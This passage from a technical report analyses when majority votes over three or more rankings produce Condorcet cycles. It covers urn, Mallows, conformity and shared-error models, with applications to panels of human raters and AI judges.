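|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial anonymous culture | 0.14 | 25.0% | 6.25% |
| Impartial culture | 0 | 35.1% | 8.77% |
| Maximal culture | slightly positive | 36.7% | 9.17% |

The cap explains the higher rate. No ranking can have more than L raters when the average is L/2, so no lead can grow very large compared with the others, and a cycle requires three leads of similar size. In the urn model, however, a ranking that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. Dependence therefore lowers the risk in that model by concentrating votes on a few rankings, but a model can make raters dependent without doing that.

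Published figures for small groups include ties as well as cycles. When L is 8 and the average group has 24 raters, 17.8% of groups have no Condorcet winner, but ties account for part of this figure because many of those groups have an even number of raters. Ties do not affect the limit of 9.17%. This limit is also consistent with the theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues, which covers independent draws from a single population that has no majority cycle. Maximal culture averages over many populations, and 9.17% of them have a majority cycle.

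### When raters share a standard of quality

Suppose three answers have a correct order, and each rater tries to report it but sometimes makes mistakes. The statistician Colin Mallows proposed a model of this kind in 1957. It has a central ranking and a dispersion parameter φ between 0 and 1. The probability of a ranking is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs it orders differently from the central ranking. At φ = 0 everyone reports the central ranking, and at φ = 1 the model is impartial culture. Raters draw their rankings independently, so all their agreement comes from the central ranking.

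With central ranking ABC and φ = 1/2, the probability that a rater reports ABC is 38%. It is 19% for each of the two rankings that reverse one pair, 10% for each of the two that reverse two pairs, and 5% for CBA, which reverses all three. Two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and 76% prefer A to C. All three majorities in the population follow the central ranking, so the majorities in a large enough sample will too.

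Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, worked out how fast this happens. For three items and n raters, the chance that the top item in the central ranking fails to be the Condorcet winner is approximately

√(2/(πn)) · φ^⌈n/2⌉/(1 − φ) · (2/(1 + φ))^n,

where ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Apart from slowly changing factors, each additional rater multiplies this chance by 2√φ/(1 + φ), which is below 1 whenever φ is. The failure rate therefore falls exponentially. With an odd number of raters, it is an upper limit on the chance of a cycle, since the group may also fail by choosing a different Condorcet winner. Caizergues and colleagues describe a companion result, for the item at the bottom of the central ranking, as a generalisation of Condorcet's jury theorem.

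For φ = 1/2, the expression gives a failure rate of about 0.03% with 101 raters. The rate falls more slowly with group size when raters are less reliable. At φ = 0.8, only five raters in nine prefer A to B, and it takes about a thousand raters to bring the rate down to 0.02%.

Two raters agree on a pair 57% of the time in the urn model with α = 1 and, averaged over the three pairs, 58% of the time in the Mallows model with φ = 1/2. The two models' cycle rates are also close for three raters, but differ more as raters are added.

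| Raters | Impartial culture | Urn, α = 1 | Mallows, φ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 101 | 8.7% | 6.2% | below 0.03% |
| Limit | 8.77% | 6.25% | 0 |

Agreement between pairs of raters is therefore a poor guide to the cycle rate in a large panel. In the Mallows model, the agreement comes from a single ranking, which has no cycle. In the urn model, it comes from whatever mixture of rankings the early draws happen to produce, and one mixture in sixteen is cyclic. The Mallows model is the more natural choice for questions with correct answers, such as which of three proofs has the fewest errors. It suits matters of taste less well, because groups with different tastes may have no common central ranking.

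### Measures of group coherence

Gehrlein and his co-authors have also looked for features of a group's preferences that predict cycles without assuming a particular model of how the preferences arose. In 1976, R. Abrams considered an early candidate, the sum of the squared shares of the six rankings. This is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a population hold the same ranking. It equals 1/6 under impartial culture and 1 when everyone agrees. Gehrlein and Lepelley report that cycles tend to become less common as this measure rises, even among independent voters, but that the relationship weakens when the number of voters is very large.

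Three populations with almost the same value, about 1/3, show how badly it can fail:

- The rankings ABC, ACB and BAC have a third of the population each. Everyone prefers A to C, and two-thirds prefer A to B and B to C, so cycles vanish in large samples.
- One ranking and its reverse have 40% each, and the other four rankings have 5% each. Every pair is tied in the population, and a large sample has a cycle 5.7% of the time.
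- ABC, BCA and CAB have a third each, as in Condorcet's example, and a large sample almost always has a cycle.

The measure records how concentrated the rankings are but not which rankings they are.

Later measures are based on the positions items occupy in raters' rankings. One counts how many raters put each item last and takes the smallest of the three counts. If it is zero, some item is never last, and the preferences are single-peaked. This can happen when the items differ along one dimension. For example, if raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer, and each rater prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, nobody will rank the medium one last. Similar counts detect an item that is never first (single-troughed preferences) or never in the middle (polarised preferences).

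Any of these conditions rules out a cycle. A cycle in one direction requires all three leads, x, y and z, to be positive, so ABC, BCA and CAB must each have at least one supporter. Each item is first in one of these rankings, second in another and last in the third. If no rater puts a particular item in a particular position, one of the three rankings has no supporters and the cycle cannot occur. The same argument applies to the opposite cycle and the three reversed rankings.

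A group that nearly meets one of these conditions is also fairly safe from cycles. Suppose only two raters out of 101 put B last. Then at most two hold CAB, so z is at most 2, and a cycle in this direction requires x and y to differ by less than two votes. *The Unexpected Behavior of Plurality Rule* reports that a Condorcet winner is very likely when preferences are close to being single-peaked, single-troughed or polarised. Gehrlein and Lepelley conclude in *Voting Paradoxes and Group Coherence* (2011) that cycles should be rare when there are few candidates and voters show any significant coherence on any of several such measures.

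Raters can be coherent in this sense without agreeing. A population divided evenly between ABC and CBA never has a cycle and is perfectly single-peaked, since B is never last, but two of its members agree on a pair no more often than chance. Earlier work had found that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of different rankings in a group rises. Gehrlein, Lepelley and Moyouwou (2014), in *Voters' preference diversity, concepts of agreement and Condorcet's paradox*, found a much less clear relationship when they measured how close a group comes to having a given number of rankings. They connect their results with the philosopher Christian List's distinction between agreement about the answer and agreement about the dimension on which the options differ.

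An analyst needs complete rankings to calculate these measures. A split-pair dataset doesn't show which item a rater would have put last, and an AI judge whose own labels form a cycle has no last item.

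## What happens when raters influence one another?

In Berg's urn model, a rater either picks a ranking at random or copies one earlier rater's whole ranking. People in a discussion more often respond to the overall balance of opinion. When they hear that most of the group prefers A to B, they become more likely to prefer A too. This influence prevents cycles much more effectively than copying does. If it is strong enough, cycles almost disappear from large groups, even though no ranking starts with an advantage.

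### A model of conformity

Raffaelli and Marsili begin with a large population in which each rater privately holds a random ranking. The ranking a rater submits may differ from the private one, and the rater's satisfaction with it is

(1 − ε) × (agreement with own ranking) + ε × (agreement with the majority).

Agreement with one's own ranking is the number of pairs on which the two rankings match minus the number on which they differ. Agreement with the majority is calculated the same way, except that each pair counts in proportion to its margin, so a 60–40 majority counts for 0.2 and a unanimous one for 1. The weight ε ranges from 0, for raters who ignore the group, to 1, for raters who care only about the group.

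Suppose that raters always submit the ranking that satisfies them most. If everyone starts by submitting their private ranking, nobody has a reason to change at any ε below 1, because the margins in a large random population are a tiny share of the group and have almost no influence. But if ε is above 1/2 and everyone already submits the same ranking, nobody has a reason to change either, because even a rater whose private ranking is the exact reverse gains more by conforming than by dissenting. The same population can therefore end up in very different states.

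Raffaelli and Marsili add noise to find out which state is more likely. Raters take turns reconsidering, and each submits a given ranking with probability proportional to exp(β × satisfaction). They choose at random when β = 0 and almost always choose the most satisfying ranking when β is large. The noise can represent mistakes, experimentation or unobserved tastes. When there is almost no noise, consensus becomes the more likely state once ε exceeds 2/3, meaning the majority counts more than twice as much as a rater's own ranking. Even then, a simulated population can stay in its disordered state for a very long time.

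Koehler and Mossel (2024), in *A phase transition in Arrow's theorem with three alternatives*, analyse the case ε = 1 rigorously. In this case, raters have no fixed ranking of their own. Personal taste enters only as noise, and β measures how strongly the majority influences each rater. Physicists call this a mean-field model because every rater influences every other equally. Suppose β = 0.5 and the group prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60–40. A rater who reconsiders has a 22% chance of submitting ABC and a 12% chance of submitting CBA. Without influence, both chances would be 17%.

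### Why conformity removes cycles

For three items and a large group, Koehler and Mossel prove that

chance of a Condorcet winner = (3/2π)·arccos(3/(4β − 9)) if β < 3/4, and 1 if β > 3/4.

The table shows how the chance of a cycle falls as β rises. At β = 0, the chance is Guilbaud's result for impartial culture. The two variances are those of the cyclic and transitive parts of the margins, after the margins are divided by √n.

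| β | Cyclic variance | Transitive variance (each direction) | Margin correlation ρ | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 2 | −0.38 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 4 | −0.43 | 3.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 20 | −0.48 | 0.9% |
| above 0.75 | – | – | – | 0 |

The formula follows from how conformity reweights the possible outcomes. In the long run, the probability of any particular set of submitted rankings is proportional to exp(βQ/2n), where Q is the sum of the squares of the three margins. Conformity therefore favours wide margins, whichever item is ahead. With 1,000 raters and β = 0.5, a set of rankings with a margin of 32 votes on every pair is about twice as likely as one in which every pair is tied.

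Without influence, the scaled margins are approximately Gaussian, with the variances in the first row of the table. A Gaussian with variance v has a density proportional to exp(−y²/2v). Conformity multiplies this density by exp(βy²/2), which subtracts β from the inverse variance 1/v. The inverse variance falls from 3 to 3 − β in the cyclic direction, and from 3/4 to 3/4 − β in each transitive direction. The resulting margin correlation is −3/(9 − 4β), and the general formula for Gaussian margins gives the chance of a cycle.

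As β approaches 3/4, the transitive variance grows without limit, but the cyclic variance rises only to 0.44. A cycle occurs only if the cyclic part outweighs the transitive part, so cycles become increasingly unlikely. Much of a rigorous proof consists of showing that rare, very wide margins do not invalidate the Gaussian approximation below the threshold, since conformity makes such margins more likely.

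The threshold can also be understood in terms of feedback. Suppose small majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all by the same margin. No ranking can follow all three, so their influences partly cancel, and a rater who reconsiders leans towards each majority by only β/3 times its margin. Now suppose the small majorities fit the ranking ABC, and the margin for A over C is twice each of the other two. Their influences reinforce one another, and the rater leans towards each majority by 4β/3 times its margin. If β is above 3/4, this lean is larger than the existing margin, so the margins grow as more raters reconsider. In the cyclic case, the margins would grow this way only if β were above 3.

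Below the threshold, influence can lower the cycle rate while leaving individual raters almost uncorrelated. In a group of 1,000 with β = 0.5, it more than halves the cycle rate, to 3.9%, yet the variances in the table imply a correlation of only about 0.002 between two raters' labels on the same pair. The urn model with α = 1 has a correlation of 0.14 but a higher cycle rate, 6.25%. A rater who copies a ranking copies both its cyclic and transitive parts, so copying increases both variances by the same factor. Leaning towards the majority at β = 0.5 triples the transitive variance but increases the cyclic variance by only a fifth. An analyst who compared raters two at a time would probably not notice the correlation this produces.

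### Above the threshold

When β is above 3/4, a large group settles near one of the six rankings, each with equal probability. The margins are then a fixed share of the group instead of around √n votes. Solving the model's equations for β = 1 shows that if the group settles on ABC, 76% of raters prefer A to B, 76% prefer B to C and 92% prefer A to C.

This resembles the Mallows model, except that the central ranking arises by chance as the raters influence one another, instead of existing before anyone votes. A second group of the same kind might settle on the ranking CBA, so the absence of cycles in such a group is no evidence that its favourite item is the best.

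Koehler and Mossel prove that, for any fixed β above 3/4, the chance of a cycle falls exponentially as raters are added. The rate depends on β, so when β is only just above 3/4, the group may have to be very large before cycles become negligible. They do not prove what happens at β = 3/4. The chance of a Condorcet winner tends to 1 as β approaches 3/4 from below, which strongly suggests that it is also 1 at 3/4.

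Raffaelli and Marsili had already located the threshold with a heuristic argument and estimated the frequency of transitive majorities by simulation. Koehler and Mossel gave a proof in the 2020 preprint of their paper, although they used computer-generated plots to identify the most likely outcomes above the threshold. In an appendix, they sketch a weaker argument that still rules out cycles in large groups without using plots.

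### More than three items

A fully transitive majority becomes much less likely among independent raters as the number of items S grows. Raffaelli and Marsili found that influence can reverse this. For ε = 1, they place the threshold at β = 3/(S + 1), which is 0.75 for three items, 0.5 for five and 0.27 for ten. A large group with β = 0.4 is therefore below the threshold with five items and above it with seven. If ε is between 2/3 and 1, the chance of a fully transitive majority can also fall at first as items are added, then rise to 1.

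The threshold falls because the transitive variance per rater, (S + 1)/3, increases with the number of items, S. Each extra item adds comparisons that help determine the positions of the others, so the influences on different pairs reinforce one another more. Raffaelli and Marsili attribute the effect to the requirement that everyone submit a ranking, which makes the pairs more dependent on one another as S grows.

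The result assumes that β, the pull on each pair, stays the same as pairs are added, which may not be true of human raters. Under this assumption, a rater feels three pulls when choosing among three items and 45 when choosing among ten. If raters instead had a fixed amount of attention to give to the majority's views and divided it evenly among the pairs, the total pull needed for consensus would rise from 2.25 with three items to 5 with five, so consensus would become harder as the list grew. A constant β is more natural for an AI judge that receives the group's current tally on every pair each time it votes.

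For more than three items, the proven results leave a range of β unresolved. In the 2020 preprint, Koehler and Mossel prove that a large group behaves much like a group of independent raters when β is below 1/(S − 1), but not when β is above 3/(S + 1). With four items, these bounds are 0.33 and 0.6. The upper bound is never more than three times the lower one. They conjecture that the true threshold is the upper bound, which agrees with Raffaelli and Marsili's numerical work. They have not proved that cycles disappear, even above the upper bound.

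### Can another voting rule avoid cycles?

Majority voting sometimes produces cycles, and *Mean-Field Models and Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler, 2025) considers whether a different rule could avoid inconsistent results, using the example of conference attendees choosing a restaurant. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that, with three or more items, any rule that meets two conditions either follows a single rater, the "dictator", or gives an inconsistent result for some set of rankings. The first condition, unanimity, requires the group to prefer A to B if every rater does. The second, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the group's preference between A and B to depend only on the raters' preferences between A and B.

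Ranked-choice voting never produces a cycle, but only because it breaks the second condition. Whether A finishes ahead of B can depend on where raters place C. The same is true of the Borda count, which gives each item points for its position in each ranking. An analyst who has only pairwise labels from different raters cannot calculate either result in the usual way, which is one reason rules that decide each pair separately matter for preference data.

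Arrow's theorem guarantees only that some set of rankings causes trouble. With three items and n independent raters, each particular set has a probability of 6^(−n), or about one in 60 million for ten raters. A clever rule might therefore have made paradoxes so rare in large groups that nobody needed to worry about them. In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), Mossel ruled this out for rules that decide each pair separately when raters draw their rankings from impartial culture. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, the same for any number of raters, such that one of two things is true:

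- The rule gives the same result as a trivial rule with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
- The rule gives an inconsistent result with a probability of at least δ.

This ε measures distance from a trivial rule and is unrelated to the weight on conformity. For three items, a trivial rule either follows one rater, always puts a particular item first, or always puts a particular item last. If A always comes first, for example, the only contest left is between B and C, and a single contest cannot create a cycle.

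The guarantee can be extremely weak. Keller (2012) notes in *A tight quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem* that Mossel's proof gives δ = exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C. At ε = 0.1, δ is exp(−C × 10²¹), a probability too small to matter in a real vote. Keller proved a stronger guarantee and showed that it is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem matters because δ does not shrink as the group grows, so adding raters cannot make the problem disappear.

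Koehler and Mossel extend Mossel's theorem to raters who influence one another, for three items and any β below 3/4. Their proof compares the probability of each set of rankings with and without influence. Below the threshold, the scaled margins are usually moderate, so for typical outcomes the factor exp(βQ/2n) is neither huge nor tiny, however many raters there are. An event with substantial probability among independent raters therefore also has substantial probability under influence, and vice versa. This means that a rule that makes paradoxes vanishingly rare under influence also makes them vanishingly rare among independent raters, and by Mossel's theorem, only rules close to trivial ones do that.

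Above the threshold, the argument and its conclusion both fail. The margins are then a fixed share of the group, which almost never happens among independent raters, and ordinary majority voting avoids paradoxes with probability approaching 1. So for three items, no non-trivial rule of this kind starts to work at a lower level of influence than majority voting. Just below the threshold, the guaranteed rate of paradoxes must be small, since the rate of majority cycles tends to zero there. Whether majority voting is the first rule to succeed in other models of influence is an open question.

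### Deliberation among raters with similar views

In the conformity model, raters listen equally to everyone. Columbu, De Martino and Giansanti (2007), in *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model*, simulated raters who listen only to those whose rankings are close enough to their own. The distance between two rankings is the share of pairs that they order differently, and a range R sets how far a rater listens. The procedure is as follows:

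1. Give every rater a random ranking.
2. Pick a rater at random and find the majority preferences of everyone within distance R.
3. If those preferences are transitive, the rater adopts them as a new ranking. If they contain a cycle, the rater keeps the old one.
4. After many such updates, take a majority vote of the whole group.

With 1,001 raters and five items, the final majority is fully transitive about 54% of the time when raters don't interact. Small interaction ranges (R) hardly change this rate. It is much higher between about R = 0.6 and R = 0.9, reaching 90% at R = 0.8, and falls back to about 54% by R = 1. The gain is larger with more than five items, but there is no gain with four.

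Setting R = 1 doesn't help because every rater then consults the whole group. If the group's majority preferences are transitive, the first rater to update adopts them and the others follow, so the raters become unanimous. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, no rater changes their preferences.

The best range is surprisingly close to this. Five items make ten pairs, so a rater with R = 0.8 ignores only those who disagree on nine or ten pairs, about one rater in 24 at the start. Raters with different rankings then consult slightly different groups, and some of these groups may have transitive majorities even when the whole population does not. That would let some raters move and break the deadlock. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the lack of any gain with four items. Columbu and colleagues have not solved the model mathematically, and they expect that a different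 measure of distance might change the results.

The gain in consistency comes with a loss of diversity. With more than five items and R = 0.8, only about a tenth of the possible rankings remain after the discussion, and a large bloc of raters ends up with identical rankings. Columbu and colleagues call this herding. They still take the results as support for the view that deliberation reduces cycles, provided the range is right. A panel meant to record how opinions differ loses much of that information before it votes.

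### How closely does uniform influence resemble real raters?

None of these models applies to annotators who work alone and never see one another's labels, even if their training was similar, because they have no majority to follow. The models are more relevant to voters who follow opinion polls, committees that discuss options before voting, and AI judges that read one another's verdicts.

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) directly measured the majority's influence on language models. Each agent saw the other agents' current opinions and then chose between two options that had no merits to distinguish them. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to ½[1 + tanh(βm)], where m is the first option's margin as a share of the group. This is the conformity model's rule for two items and ε = 1, and its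 threshold of β = 1 matches Raffaelli and Marsili's formula 3/(S + 1) when S = 2.

Several of the models, which date from 2023 and 2024, were well above that threshold. The time that groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree matched the theory with β = 3.75, five times the threshold for three items. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned slightly against small majorities. For most models, β fell as the group grew, and De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups stop reaching full agreement at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o. But full agreement requires a stronger pull than a stable majority does, and by their formula β is still about 1.7 and 2.2 at those two sizes. If the same pull acted on every pair in a three-item ranking, cycles would be rare in such groups. This is an extrapolation, because an experiment with two options cannot produce a cycle.

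The extrapolation is weakest for close contests. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examined these results and traced the decline of β in larger groups to agents' difficulty reading long lists of opinions. Agents recognised a 75–25 majority perfectly at every group size, but they became worse at detecting a slight majority as the list grew. Cycles among evenly divided raters depend on slight majorities. In a group of 1,000, chance typically produces a margin of 32 votes, or 516 to 484, and agents that fail to detect this lead won't be swayed by it. Showing agents the vote count instead of a list might therefore reduce cycles, but it would also encourage herding.

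Influence among AI agents is also uneven. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted a model with separate strengths for links between agents who agree and links between agents who disagree. The links between agents who agree were stronger in groups built from each of four language models. The overall effect still favoured consensus, but the pattern is closer to that of Columbu and colleagues' raters than to uniform influence. In their 2020 preprint, Koehler and Mossel think it plausible that uniform influence is the best case for avoiding paradoxes. For instance, if each rater responds only to a single partner, strong influence can be less effective at avoiding them than moderate influence.

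The conformity model also assumes that no ranking has an advantage at the start. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let AI agents exchange messages over several rounds and scored the opinions they expressed. The agents usually reached a consensus, and their disagreement shrank exponentially. The opinion they settled on depended largely on the subject and on the models' built-in biases, and hardly at all on their initial opinions. A shared bias therefore seems to determine the outcome here, rather than chance as in the conformity model.

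*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) adapts physicists' models of magnets to study such biases in AI debates. It builds on the Ising model, in which each agent takes one of two positions, and the Potts model, which allows more than two. Because each agent holds a single position instead of a ranking, these models can describe how a group comes to favour one answer but not whether its preferences over three answers are consistent.

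If the agents share a bias about a single pair, discussion may entrench the error. The worst outcome is that the raters converge on a cycle. This can't happen in the conformity model, where every rater must submit a ranking, but it can happen with AI judges that label each pair separately.

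## When does correlation fail to reduce cycles, or make them more common?

Large groups avoid cycles in the conformity model because every rater responds to everyone else and must submit a consistent ranking. If each rater responds only to a partner, influence barely changes the cycle rate. If raters label each pair separately, conformity and shared errors can raise the rate to 25% for three evenly matched items. Some splits of the population into three blocs always produce a cycle.

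### Copies and partners

Suppose a developer runs each judge on an AI panel twice and gets the same labels both times. Every margin doubles but none changes sign, so the doubled panel has a cycle exactly when the original panel had one. The margin correlation ρ stays the same because the variances and covariances of the margins all quadruple. If three independent judges each give the same labels in all five runs, the panel has 15 votes on each pair. Under impartial culture, its majorities still form a cycle 5.6% of the time, as with three raters, rather than 8.2%, as with fifteen independent raters.

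Raters in Berg's urn model also copy one another, but there the cycle rate in large groups falls, to 6.25% when α = 1. It falls because copying in the urn is uneven, so a few big clusters can outvote everyone else. When every rater has the same number of copies, no cluster grows relative to the others.

Koehler and Mossel analyse a looser kind of copying, in which a large group splits into pairs and each rater responds only to one partner. They call this the perfect-matching model. Each rater is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. Given the partner's ranking, a rater's own ranking follows a Mallows model centred on it, with φ = e^(−2β), where β is the strength of the influence. Their formula for the chance of a Condorcet winner simplifies to Gaussian margins with

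ρ = −(1 + 2φ)/(3 + 4φ + 2φ²).

ρ equals −1/3 both without influence (φ = 1) and when partners always agree (φ = 0). In between, ρ is slightly more negative and cycles are slightly rarer. The chance of a Condorcet winner rises from 91.2% to a peak of 92.9% at β ≈ 0.503, then falls back to 91.2%. The other figures in the table were calculated for this report from the same model.

| β | Partners hold the same ranking | Partners are one swap apart | Chance of a cycle |
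|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 31.5% | 38.2% | 7.5% |
| 0.503 | 48.8% | 35.7% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 76.3% | 20.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 96.4% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 8.8% |

Koehler and Mossel explain the last row by noting that two perfectly correlated partners act like a single independent rater. They find the middle of the range harder to explain from first principles, but the cyclic and transitive parts of the margins offer a starting point. For example, partners with the rankings ABC and BAC differ by one swap of neighbouring items. Their labels cancel on A–B, and they agree on the other two pairs, so their combined labels on A–B, B–C and C–A are 0, +2 and −2. These sum to zero, so the partners contribute nothing to the cyclic part. They vote like two raters who consider A and B tied, and ties make cycles rarer.

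Identical partners, however, double both the transitive and the cyclic variance, leaving their ratio unchanged. Moderate influence helps because many partners are close without being identical. At the peak, the transitive variance is 58% higher than with independent partners, while the cyclic variance is only 24% higher. As influence grows further, more partners become identical, and both increases approach 100%.

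Pairing removes at most about a fifth of cycles, whereas conformity to the whole group at β = 0.5 removes more than half. Koehler and Mossel take the decline after the peak as a warning that more coordination within tightly knit subcommunities can make cycles more common. They expect similar behaviour in a group of a few dense communities with very few links between them.

In an extreme case, a thousand raters form five equal communities, and each community settles on its own ranking at random. The result is the same as a vote among five independent raters, which has a cycle 6.9% of the time under impartial culture. If all thousand raters formed one community and settled on the same ranking, there would be no cycle.

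Koehler and Mossel prove that, for the paired group at every finite β, any voting rule that decides each pair of items separately is either close to trivial or gives inconsistent results at a rate that does not vanish as the group grows. The comparison with independent raters that they used for the conformity model fails here, because in a large group the influence can be detected by counting how often partners agree. They leave open whether the best possible rule would also perform best at β ≈ 0.503.

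### Three blocs

Suppose raters compare three chatbot answers and fall into three groups. Those who care most about accuracy rank the answers A, B, C. Those who want brevity rank them B, C, A, and those who care about tone rank them C, A, B. If each group has less than half of the votes, a cycle is certain, even when the raters within each group agree completely. As in Condorcet's example, two groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and any two groups together outvote the third.

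With shares of 45%, 30% and 25%, the narrowest of the three majorities is 55–45. If the largest group grows to 49%, the narrowest majority is 51–49 and the cycle remains, but it disappears if the group reaches 51%.

More unity within the groups makes the cycle more secure. Let the three groups be equal in size, and let each group's members follow a Mallows model centred on the group's ranking. By a calculation made here, the expected margin on each pair, as a share of all raters, is

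(1 − φ)(1 − φ + φ²) / (3(1 + φ)(1 + φ + φ²)).

The margin of each majority is positive for every φ below 1, so even groups whose members agree only loosely produce a cycle if there are enough raters. At φ = 1/2, the three majorities are about 52–48, which makes a cycle almost certain with 10,000 raters. When the members of each group agree completely (φ = 0), the majorities are 67–33.

When raters form three equal groups and everyone in a group gives the same ranking, two raters picked at random agree on a given pair 56% of the time. The rate is almost the same in the urn model with α = 1, where large sets of raters rarely have a majority cycle.

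The blocs can produce a cycle even if they include only slightly more than half the population. Suppose the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB have 17% of the population each, and their three reversals have a little over 16% each. The population then has a cycle with majorities of about 50.3%, and a sample of a million raters would almost certainly reproduce it. The worst-case theorem of Tsetlin and colleagues does not cover such populations.

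Whether blocs cause a cycle, though, depends on which rankings they hold. Three equal blocs that each choose a ranking independently and at random produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time, the same rate as three individual raters choosing that way. A combination of rankings that produces a cycle can persist where groups of raters have lasting differences in what they value.

### Conformity one pair at a time

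Raffaelli and Marsili also study raters who hold a consistent private ranking but can submit inconsistent labels. Such a rater can adopt the majority's label on C–A without changing the labels on A–B and B–C, so the pairs behave like separate votes between two options. For raters who care only about the group's opinion, a lasting majority forms on each pair once β exceeds 1, regardless of the number of items.

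With three items, such a group can settle into eight combinations of majorities, of which six are transitive and two are cycles. If raters care only about the group, all eight are equally likely in the model, so a quarter of large groups settle on a cycle. At β = 1.5, the model's equations give a majority of 93% on each pair, and about 80% of the raters in a group with a cycle would have the same cycle in their own labels. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 combinations are transitive, so about 12% of large groups would have a consistent ranking.

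AI agents that discuss one comparison at a time may be more like these raters than like raters who submit complete rankings. Several of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested had β well above 1. If such agents decided A–B, B–C and C–A in three separate discussions, with no memory of the earlier ones, a quarter of the outcomes should be cycles. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

Below the threshold, Raffaelli and Marsili find that the chance of a transitive majority falls towards 6/8 as raters' choices become noisier. Let w be the weight a rater gives to conformity, and let t = tanh(β(1 − w)), which measures how closely a rater's labels follow the private ranking. For three items, their result can be rearranged as

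ρ = −t² / (3[t² + (1 − t²)(1 − βw(1 − t²))]).

At β = 1, the chance of a cycle rises with the weight on conformity, w, from 15.7% when raters ignore the group (w = 0) to 20.1% at w = 0.5, 22.6% at w = 0.8 and 25% when only conformity counts (w = 1). These percentages were calculated for this report. Cycles become more common because only a rater's private ranking links their labels on different pairs, and conformity reduces the weight on that ranking.

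Following the majority can also make cycles less common, because it amplifies any consistency that remains in the group's margins. When private rankings still have some weight, the cycle rate therefore returns to 8.8% as the group approaches the threshold for lasting majorities. So pairwise conformity does not always cause cycles, but it does when it leaves the raters' own rankings with little influence.

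A simpler example isolates the weakened link. Suppose raters are independent and draw their rankings from impartial culture, but each label flips with probability ε, perhaps because a rater clicks the wrong button. A label then equals the intended one, on average, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The product of a rater's labels on two pairs averages −1/3 without flips, so with flips

ρ = −(1 − 2ε)²/3.

The table gives results calculated for this report, and those for one and three raters are exact. For one rater, the chance of a cycle is ε(1 − ε).

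| Flip probability ε | One rater's own labels | Majority of three | Majority of many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 9.0% | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| 0.2 | 16.0% | 18.2% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The majority is less consistent than a single rater at every error rate below 50%. Adding raters doesn't help, because the items are evenly matched. The rankings and the flips both affect the margins by amounts that grow like the square root of the number of raters, so their relative size stays about the same. If most raters preferred the same ranking, a larger group would average out the flips.

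### Shared errors on single pairs

Adding more raters does not average out an error they all share on a pair. Suppose all raters share an error on each of the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A, that the three errors are independent, and that each is equally likely to favour either item in its pair. Let τ² be the resulting correlation between two raters' labels on the same pair.

The variance of each margin is n(1 + (n − 1)τ²), since each of the n raters is now correlated with the n − 1 others. The covariance between two different margins is still −n/3. It comes only from the link between each rater's own labels, because the pushes on different pairs are unrelated. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

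ρ ≈ −1 / (3(1 + (n − 1)τ²)).

I did this calculation for this report and found no published source for it. It treats the margins as Gaussian and assumes that the items are evenly matched apart from the errors, and that the errors do not change the correlation of −1/3 within each rater. The expression 1 + (n − 1)τ² also appears in the formula for the effective number of judges. If shared pair-specific errors make a panel of eleven equivalent to only 5.5 independent judges, ρ is half its usual size.

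| Raters | τ² = 0 | τ² = 0.02 | τ² = 0.1 | τ² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 8.8% | 11.6% | 17.0% | 21.0% |
| 101 | 8.8% | 19.7% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| 1,001 | 8.8% | 24.2% | 24.8% | 24.9% |

The Gaussian approximation slightly overstates the cycle rate in small panels. More importantly, even a correlation of 0.02, which an analyst could easily overlook, brings the rate in a panel of 1,001 raters close to 25%. As the panel grows, shared errors become easier to see in the margins and the consistency of individual raters matters less. In the urn model, where raters share whole rankings, correlation makes cycles less common.

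The assumption about the link within each rater may not hold. A shared error could replace part of a rater's own judgement, which would weaken the link and raise the cycle rate. For eleven raters with τ² = 0.1, the rate rises from 17% to 18% if the model adds a shared bias to each rater's private scores for the items, and to 22% if it lets raters sometimes ignore their own view of a pair and give the shared answer.

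Hazła and colleagues find the same 25% cycle rate for elections where every contest is nearly tied, but shared errors can produce it even with clear majorities. At τ² = 0.1, the shared error typically turns an even split into about 66–34, so a recount or a second panel with the same bias would confirm the result.

Real differences in quality reduce the risk of a cycle but may not remove it. Suppose quality alone would give A a 60–40 lead over B, B a 60–40 lead over C, and A a 70–30 lead over C. If normally distributed shared errors of the same size (τ² = 0.1) shift these leads, about 12% of very large groups still have a cycle. With independent errors, the rate would fall to zero as the group grew.

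A bias that is not random from pair to pair can produce cycles more than 25% of the time. For example, the judges' preference for much longer answers led to a unanimous cycle.

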